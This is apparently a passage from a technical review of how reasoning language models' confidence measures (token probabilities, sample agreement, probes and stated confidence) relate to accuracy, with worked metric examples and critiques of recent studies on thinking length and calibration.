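Multiplying the probabilities of ten tokens at 0.95 each gives 0.60, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one, and many researchers use an average per token instead. Both figures measure the probability of the exact wording, so "Morton" and "Jelly Roll Morton" compete for probability even though they name the same musician. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, also test a method that combines asking the model with reading its probabilities. They show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

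Agreement among repeated samples, the measure Yao and colleagues used, needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one. It also assigns high confidence to a wrong answer that the model repeats. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measures how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, they matched 51% of the time with thinking on and 38% with it off.

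A probe calculates confidence from the model's internal state $h$, a long list of numbers, as $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ separately for each model, using answers they have marked right or wrong. The probe picks up anything that separates right from wrong answers in those examples, including how hard the question is.

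| Source | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Only the model's text | Any guaranteed link to the evidence for the answer |
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | Other wordings, and other traces the model could have written |
| Agreement | Many samples per question | Errors the model makes every time |
| Probe | Internal states and marked answers | Whether the model uses the information |

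### After the trace has settled the answer

In a reasoning model, the answer follows a trace, and this changes what the answer-token probability means. If $r$ is a trace, the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over every trace the model could write. The answer-token probability after a single trace $r$ is only $P(a \mid x, r)$.

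Suppose a model multiplies 48 by 27 ten times. Six traces conclude 1296 and four conclude 1286, and each time the model copies the trace's conclusion into its answer with a probability of 0.99. The answer-token probability is therefore 0.99 whether the answer is right or wrong. It misses the uncertainty about which trace the model would write, because the trace is already fixed when the model reaches the answer. Agreement between samples includes that uncertainty, because each sample has a new trace, and it gives 1296 a confidence of 0.6.

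Welch, Konuk and Smith call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL-8B. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the trace converged on 3 inches. The probability of the wrong answer rose sharply during the trace and ended higher than it was without one. Across their tests, answer-token probability became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the models reasoned, often while accuracy improved, but agreement remained reliable.

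Text models show similar problems. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.251 for answer-token probability and 0.178 for the model's stated numerical confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that in Qwen3-8B, higher answer-token probability was associated with correct answers when thinking was off but with wrong answers when it was on.

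The measure can still show how well an answer follows from its trace. In the mismatches that Li, Krishnan and Padman examined, the answer the model gave was usually improbable.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

To calculate ECE, researchers sort $N$ answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with an average confidence of $\text{conf}_b$ and an accuracy of $\text{acc}_b$:

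$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares the confidence $c_i$ in each answer with the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC, which measures discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

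Three invented models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on five answers (three right), 0.6 on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 on six answers (all right), 0.99 on four (all wrong) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1 |

Model A's accuracy is 0.6 in both bins. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3 in the upper bin and matches it in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the five answers at 0.9 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 and the five at 0.6 contribute 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. Dividing the total by ten gives 0.285. The six right and four wrong answers form 6 × 4 = 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, lower confidence in six and equal confidence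 in 12, so AUROC is 0.5.

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which four answers are wrong. Its Brier score is also better than Model A's, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

Model C is based on an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). It is badly overconfident, but a user who knew to reject all answers with confidence below 1.0 would remove every error.

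Good discrimination is useful because software can withhold the least certain answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ranked answers to TriviaQA questions by their average token log-probability and kept the top half. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Neither is a reasoning model, so neither had settled its answers in a long trace before giving them. The same procedure would not raise accuracy if it used Model B's confidence.

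### Separating self-knowledge from task skill

AUROC partly depends on how good a model is at the task, because strong evidence for an answer makes it easier both to answer correctly and to tell that the answer is correct. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′ (read "meta-d-prime").

The method assumes a task with two options, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The hit rate $H$ is the share of positive sentences the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. Task skill is

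$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, $d'$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Meta-d′ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the model's ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the model's own $d'$. If a model has a $d'$ of 2 but its ratings match those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75, which means that its confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers.

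Servajean and Servajean applied this to three models from 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. Each task used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences and confidence ratings from 1 to 5.

| Task | GPT-5: M-ratio | GPT-5: AUROC | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: M-ratio | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: AUROC | Mistral-Medium-2508: M-ratio | Mistral-Medium-2508: AUROC |
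|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the last because the last task was harder for it, not because its self-knowledge got worse. Its $d'$ fell from 3.24 to 1.26, while its M-ratio hardly changed.

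These results are weak evidence about long reasoning traces, because the tasks need hardly any reasoning and DeepSeek ran with thinking off, though GPT-5 ran at medium reasoning effort. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio is not completely independent of task skill.

Meta-d′ is a poor fit for open questions, which have no two fixed options and therefore no hit or false-alarm rate. Cacioli had used it for such questions in an earlier version of the same study, then found that the calculation pushed the M-ratio towards 1 whatever the model did. The revised version divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

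$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ stands for entropy, not the hit rate. On TriviaQA, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for Llama-3-8B-Base but only 15% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the most accurate of the four models tested.

### Measurement traps

The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives five answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets three right, then gives five others a confidence of 0.6 and gets four right. With separate bins, ECE is 0.25. With one wide bin, average confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.7, so ECE falls to 0.05 because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

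Small samples, by contrast, make good calibration look worse. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers 90% confidence will get exactly nine right only 39% of the time, and its ECE will average about 0.07. With 1,000 such answers, the average falls below 0.01.

Differences in accuracy alone can change ECE, which complicates the comparison by Yao and colleagues. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0 at 90% accuracy and 0.4 at 50%. The Brier score has the same weakness. A model that always states its average accuracy $a$ as its confidence scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%.

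ECE can leave out unfinished answers. If a model finishes 80 of 100 problems, states 80% confidence on each of those and gets 64 right, its ECE over the finished problems is 0, even though it answered only 64 of the 100 correctly. A model may also finish a problem without stating its confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B stated a usable confidence in only 72% of its responses on one question set, so figures for its stated confidence cover only those responses.

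The wording of the confidence question can restrict the answers a model gives. Cacioli cites *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which found that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Yoon and colleagues offered ten confidence ranges, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two for more than 80% of TriviaQA answers. Their main comparisons between models held up when they asked for only words or only a number. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that stated numbers and token probabilities do not measure the same thing, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

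Multiple-choice questions give the model an additional clue about whether its answer is right. Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and to pick the closest option and state 85% when it wasn't. This raised their AUROC without requiring them to judge their own reasoning.

Grading errors can also distort every measure. Cacioli's original grader often rejected correct answers that were part of a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. Correcting the grader raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's measured accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and moved the model from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The correction also largely removed an apparent pattern in which less accurate models had more informative confidence. The same problem could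 affect comparisons between reasoning models and models that give shorter answers.

### What probes find that the model does not state

The probe table by Yao and colleagues is flawed, so it does not show whether a model's internal states contain information about correctness that the model does not express. Later experiments provide better evidence.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "double-check", so that every piece contained an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked these answers as right or wrong, and a probe predicted whether each one was right from the model's internal state at the end of the piece. For the 32B distilled Qwen model, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems.

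Zhang and colleagues say all AUROC values are above 0.7 and all ECE values are below 0.1, but their tables include an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.14. The AIME test had at most 30 problems, and they discarded every response longer than 30,000 tokens. This removed five of the 30 problems for the 32B distilled Qwen model and would have excluded most endless loops.

How well the probes worked also depended on the kind of problem. For the distilled Llama 8B model, a probe trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.80 on harder mathematics but only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

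The researchers then stopped the same model as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a confidence of at least 0.9. On MATH-500, accuracy stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. The model's internal state therefore contained information that the model had not used to decide when to stop. The stability rule that Caldarella and colleagues tested on other models had reduced accuracy.

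Zhang and colleagues did not ask the models to state a confidence, but *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares stated confidence with the estimate from a probe placed between the trace and the final answer. The table shows its results for Qwen3-14B on four sets of factual questions, with a probe trained only on TriviaQA.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
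|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Besides lowering an inflated average, the probe raised AUROC on EntityQuestions from 0.81 to 0.91. Forecasting shows a smaller gap in the same direction. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe. Events the model forecast at 93% happened only 70% of the time.

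Another finding may explain why stated confidence misses this information. *Not One Belief* cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the pattern of internal activity that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern behind stated confidence.

Probes may largely be detecting how difficult the question is. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that difficulty can be read from internal states and that few probe studies control for it. The Qwen3-14B probe was much weaker at comparing several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote.

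*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds question difficulty to the baseline. "Looped" here means that the network reuses the same layers, not that its reasoning trace repeats. With difficulty included, internal states early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question, so difficulty does not explain the whole signal.

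In an extreme case, a model can contain information that its answers don't reveal at all. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on whether conclusions followed from given premises. The model answered yes in all 1,200 trials, although half the conclusions were invalid, while an internal probe classified 89.8% correctly. Some of the probe's performance came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe without access to the premises still had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises.

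Probes are least useful when a model is consistently wrong. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) finds that a probe detects near misses more often than failures caused by gaps in a model's abilities. All these probe results come from open models. Only developers can read the internal states of closed models, and comparable results for the leading closed models of 2026 do not seem to be public.

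## Whether longer thinking makes confidence more accurate

A longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances to find an error, but it can also add text supporting a wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than similar models without long traces. But in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found that raising a model's thinking budget, the number of tokens it may use before it answers, made it more overconfident.

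### Reasoning models against their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models from the same families on six sets of 1,000 questions. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts, and thinking does little to improve accuracy on them. The other four contain mathematical and non-mathematical questions from two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

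In 33 of 36 comparisons, across six models and six question sets, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The table shows ECE on the factual questions.

| Reasoning model | Counterpart | TriviaQA, counterpart | TriviaQA, reasoning | NonambigQA, counterpart | NonambigQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.195 |
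| OR1-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.297 | 0.219 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.297 | 0.226 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.302 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.207 | 0.063 | 0.403 | 0.226 |

Higher accuracy cannot fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1-32B was better calibrated than GLM-4-32B, even though it answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 64%).

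The figures for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3-32B with thinking on are identical to the last digit, as are their accuracy, Brier score and AUROC, and their results on the academic questions. Two separately trained models would not produce such a match, so one set of results is probably a copying error. Without that set, the reasoning models still do better in 27 of 30 comparisons. But if the error is in the Qwen3 row, the study loses the only one of its main comparisons that tests the same network with thinking on and off.

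A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be poorly calibrated. On NonambigQA, every reasoning model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.195. The models got roughly half of the questions wrong but rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

### Which part of the trace helps

Yoon and colleagues stopped each reasoning trace at eleven points, from start to end, and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as their traces went on. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

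The researchers then removed parts of finished traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model answer again from what was left. In one version, they used GPT-4.1 to remove expressions of doubt, such as "maybe". In another, they used it to cut every passage that did not directly support the final answer, including alternatives and backtracking.

| Trace given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
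|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the trace worsened ECE the most. On TriviaQA, the model was slightly worse calibrated with the straight argument that remained than with no trace. In the multiplication example, such an edit would keep the calculation that leads to 1296 and delete the two passages that arrived at 1286. The remaining text would not show that the problem was difficult, so the model would have no reason to state a lower confidence.

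Removing the passage in which the model assesses its confidence had little effect, and three of the six reasoning models rarely wrote one unless made to. Explicitly reflecting on confidence therefore seems to matter less than working on the question.

Without expressions of doubt, the model became more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then stated almost only 95% or 65% confidence, and its answers at 95% were mostly right. Expressing doubt had lowered its average confidence, but the model had not reliably expressed doubt about its wrong answers. Similarly, Nyandwi and colleagues found that confidence matching the strength of the reasoning in a trace was among the strongest signs of a correct answer, while expressions of doubt were not.

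The model had to continue from text that GPT-4.1 had rewritten, and the unfamiliar style could also have affected its confidence. Yoon and colleagues read 100 edited traces of each kind and judged that more than 90% met their criteria, but they checked only the content of the edits, which doesn't show how the edits affected the model.

In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they showed non-reasoning models three example traces with alternatives and backtracking, then asked them to reason in the same way. GLM-4-32B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, matching the trained reasoning model GLM-Z1-32B. Two other models improved less, from 0.135 to 0.091 and from 0.118 to 0.096. Better-calibrated confidence therefore does not require reasoning training. The set-up also affects ECE substantially, since GLM-4-32B started at 0.150 here but had an ECE of 0.084 on the same question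 set in the main comparison.

### Raising the thinking budget

Longer thinking may not further improve calibration in a model that already benefits from thinking. Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" at the end of the trace, a method called budget forcing, and found no reliable improvement in calibration. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that more reflection reduced overconfidence on tasks with several correct solutions, where a model can be overconfident because it has found only some of them. Reflection also helped models find more solutions. As tasks became more complex, models with long traces lowered their confidence, while those with short traces stayed confident and missed more solutions.

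Lacombe and colleagues used a very different task, in which models had to predict expert assessments. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with scientists' confidence in them, on a scale that includes low, medium, high and very high. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to supply them. They did the same with classifications by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which sort substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

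Lacombe and colleagues varied the thinking budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. As the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's average rating of the climate statements went from 6% to 21.3% above the scientists' average. On the cancer classifications, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget rose from 0 to 320 tokens. They call this overconfidence.

The ratings do not express the model's confidence in its own answers. If scientists have medium confidence in a statement about rainfall and the model predicts "high", it has overrated the evidence, but nobody asked how sure it was of that prediction. If asked, it might have given the prediction a 40% chance of being right, which could be well calibrated. On the cancer scale, a model that errs on the side of warning people would also count as overconfident.

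Accuracy on the climate statements did not fall steadily as the thinking budget grew. It was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. With 300 statements, the peak represents ten more correct predictions than without thinking and the drop at 768 tokens represents 18 fewer, so chance could explain some of the variation.

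Lacombe and colleagues also gave a search engine to a larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. However, the published reports print the label directly after each statement, so a search could return the answer. The experiment shows that longer thinking can make a model overrate scientific evidence, which is a risk for anyone who asks it about health or climate, but it is weak evidence about calibration in the usual sense.

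Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked models how confident they were in their own answers. They propose that a model commits to an early hypothesis and then writes text that fits it, so its confidence rises while its accuracy stays the same. They tested this with 47 trick questions and used instructions to set four levels of reasoning, from a direct answer to a full solution with several approaches. Only Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning training, ran at all four levels.

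| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The published ECE values cannot be right for these answers. The average size of the gaps in the separate bins can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy:

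$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \left|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\right|$$

With the most reasoning, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.245, so ECE must be at least 0.245, not 0.015. The other columns are evidence against the proposed harm. Confidence was above 95% at every level of reasoning, and overconfidence halved between no reasoning and the most reasoning because accuracy rose.

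The data are also thin, since only 574 of 1,368 responses across both models contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is uncertain, which would make the remaining answers look too confident. The study's hypothesis about early commitment is plausible, but its numbers are weak evidence.

### One set of answers, three measures of confidence

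Welch and colleagues show that reasoning can improve one measure of confidence and worsen another on the same task. They ran four open models that answer questions about images, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The tasks were naming the breed of a cat or dog, everyday knowledge questions (OK-VQA), mathematics (MathVista) and expert academic questions (MMMU-Pro). The table summarises results for the 16 combinations of model and task, with ECE averaged across all 16.

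| Confidence measure | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3 of 16 |
| Model's probability that its answer is correct, when asked | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.34 | 0.24 | 16 of 16 |

Reasoning made token probabilities less calibrated but made agreement between sampled answers more calibrated. On average, the best measure with reasoning was hardly better than the best one without it. With reasoning, the better measure was agreement, which requires ten samples, rather than token probabilities, which require one.

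Reasoning may make token probabilities less reliable because the trace has already settled the answer. Welch and colleagues tested this on OK-VQA by masking every mention of the predicted answer in the trace and recalculating the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so much of the excess confidence came from the answer already appearing in the trace.

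Naming the answer more often in the trace raised these probabilities, even when the answer was wrong. Length itself did not inflate them. Longer traces went with lower confidence, probably because models write more about hard questions.

When the researchers asked the models whether their answers were correct, reasoning improved calibration for all four models on mathematics and academic questions but worsened it for all four on everyday knowledge. The two Qwen3-VL models wrote only about 48 tokens of reasoning on average for the everyday questions. That leaves little room to explore alternatives, and the reasoning may resemble the straight arguments that Yoon and colleagues found did little for calibration.

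Better calibration can also come with worse discrimination. When asked about its answers on mathematics, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which has reasoning training, had a lower ECE than the ordinary version (0.194 against 0.326), but its ranking score was worse (0.291 against 0.473).

### Samples that agree on a wrong answer

Agreement misses any mistake that the model repeats in every sample, even though it looks like the safest choice in these results. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tests whether thinking makes such repeated mistakes more likely. It runs Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off and draws eight answers to each problem. The table shows how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical.

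| Question set | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-32B, on | Qwen3-32B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51% | 38% | 49% | 30% |
| AIME | 26% | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| AMC (school competition mathematics) | 25% | 22% | 59% | 16% |
| GPQA Diamond | 77% | 65% | 74% | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 60% | 77% | 59% |

Thinking raised how often errors matched in all ten comparisons. GPQA questions have three wrong options, so random errors would match 33% of the time. With thinking on, the actual errors matched about 75% of the time.

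With thinking, models also fail on fewer problems, and those problems are harder, which might make their mistakes more uniform. To rule this out, the study compared only problems on which the model had made at least two mistakes both with and without thinking. Thinking still raised the figure in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

This result is compatible with the better calibration that Welch and colleagues found. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. Without thinking, it gets 60 right with an agreement of 0.7 and 40 wrong with an agreement of 0.4. With thinking, it gets 85 right with an agreement of 0.9 and 15 wrong with an agreement of 0.7. Thinking lowers ECE from 0.34 to 0.19, but a user who trusts every answer with an agreement above 0.6 accepts no wrong answers without thinking and all 15 with it.

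With thinking on, the Qwen3 models had far fewer problems on which agreement between samples could mislead, but agreement also became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. Fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 13.6% of problems with thinking on and 36.9% with it off. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of agreement on MATH-500 was 0.918 with thinking and 0.952 without it. On the other four sets, it was 0.805 with thinking and 0.869 without it.

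The study also weighted the votes by other confidence signals, including token probabilities and trace length, in 280 combinations of method, model and question set. Weighting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of them. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases.

Turning thinking on and forcing a model to think past the point where it would stop can have opposite effects on how much its answers agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites experiments by Ghosal and colleagues in which forced extra thinking made answers more varied and less accurate. More varied answers would lower agreement, which is at least a warning that something has gone wrong.

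### Answering or saying "I don't know"

A model also reveals its confidence when it decides whether to answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* measures how this decision changes with more thinking. It tests 14 models, including leading closed ones from 2025, on three sets of factual questions, without letting them search for information. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know".

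More thinking rarely made the models more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. The share of questions the models answered wrongly often rose, as the SimpleQA results show.

| Model | Change in wrong answers with more thinking, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | More than +15 |
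| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | More than +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Little or no improvement |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | More than −12 |

The increases came from the models answering more often. On SimpleQA, 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Its accuracy did not consistently improve, so most of the extra attempts must have failed. The improvements came mostly from declining more often. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier mistake by thinking longer, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer. Longer thinking therefore changed whether the models answered much more than it changed what they knew.

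In one example, GPT-OSS-20B was asked what year a scientist received an honour. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005, proposed to check the scientist's CV, which it couldn't do, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. This is only one trace, but it fits the early-commitment hypothesis better than the data Hiremath and Hiremath collected for it.

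In GPT-OSS-20B's failed SimpleQA traces, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. The figures therefore don't clearly support the study's conclusion that longer thinking brings wrong answers forward. High effort lengthened the text after the wrong answer, where the model repeated it and invented details to support it.

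The study also offers a theoretical reason why accuracy does not improve. A model cannot work out someone's birthday from general principles, and longer thinking cannot give a fixed model information it lacks. The model could still decline to answer, however long it had thought, so overconfidence is not inevitable and the extra wrong answers are a failure of self-monitoring.

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions when told to answer only if sure, so the researchers dropped that instruction for them, and the table shows how both models behaved without it. All the closed models in the study date from 2025, and none of the thinking-budget experiments described here includes a leading closed model from 2026.

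GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort on *PhantomBench* questions about things that do not exist, but more on SimpleQA. Apart from unfinished traces, one possible reason is that extra thinking can reveal a false assumption in the question, and SimpleQA questions contain none.

### Where the results still conflict

The two studies from 2025 disagree mostly because they used different tasks. Lacombe and colleagues asked models to rate the strength of scientific evidence, while Yoon and colleagues asked for the chance that the model's own answer was right. The results don't fit the explanation that some thinking helps and too much does harm, because the studies found opposite effects over the same range. As models went from no thinking to some, Lacombe and colleagues found overrating within the first few hundred tokens, whereas Yoon and colleagues found an improvement.

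How a model was trained explains less about its calibration than the 2025 study by Yao and colleagues suggested. They found that distilled models were worse calibrated than their counterparts, but Yoon and colleagues found that a distilled DeepSeek model had one of the largest improvements, from 0.129 to 0.042 on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues measured agreement in a 14-billion-parameter version and Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence in the 32-billion-parameter one, so either the measure or the model's size could explain the different results. Yoon and colleagues also found that the advantage of reasoning models grows with size.

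Differences in confidence measure and model size do not explain every contradiction between studies. Yao and colleagues found that agreement was worse calibrated in Qwen3-14B than in its non-reasoning counterpart, but Welch and colleagues found that reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in every combination they tested. Yao and colleagues compared separate models on trivia questions, while Welch and colleagues used images and changed only the prompt. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

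The calibration of stated confidence also varies between studies. On TriviaQA, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an ECE of 0.178 for Qwen3-14B. Yoon and colleagues report 0.063 for Qwen3-32B, although that figure may belong to QwQ-32B. The studies also differ in model size and prompt wording.

It is also unclear why longer thinking made GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B answer more questions wrongly but made Grok-3 mini more cautious. An experiment could narrow down the explanations by giving one model the same questions at every thinking budget, from none to the maximum, and recording its stated confidence, how well its samples agree, and whether it answers or declines. Each study described here measured only part of this.

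## Training models to state confidence that tracks accuracy

RL with verifiable rewards gives a model no reason to report doubt. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states 99% confidence or 10%.

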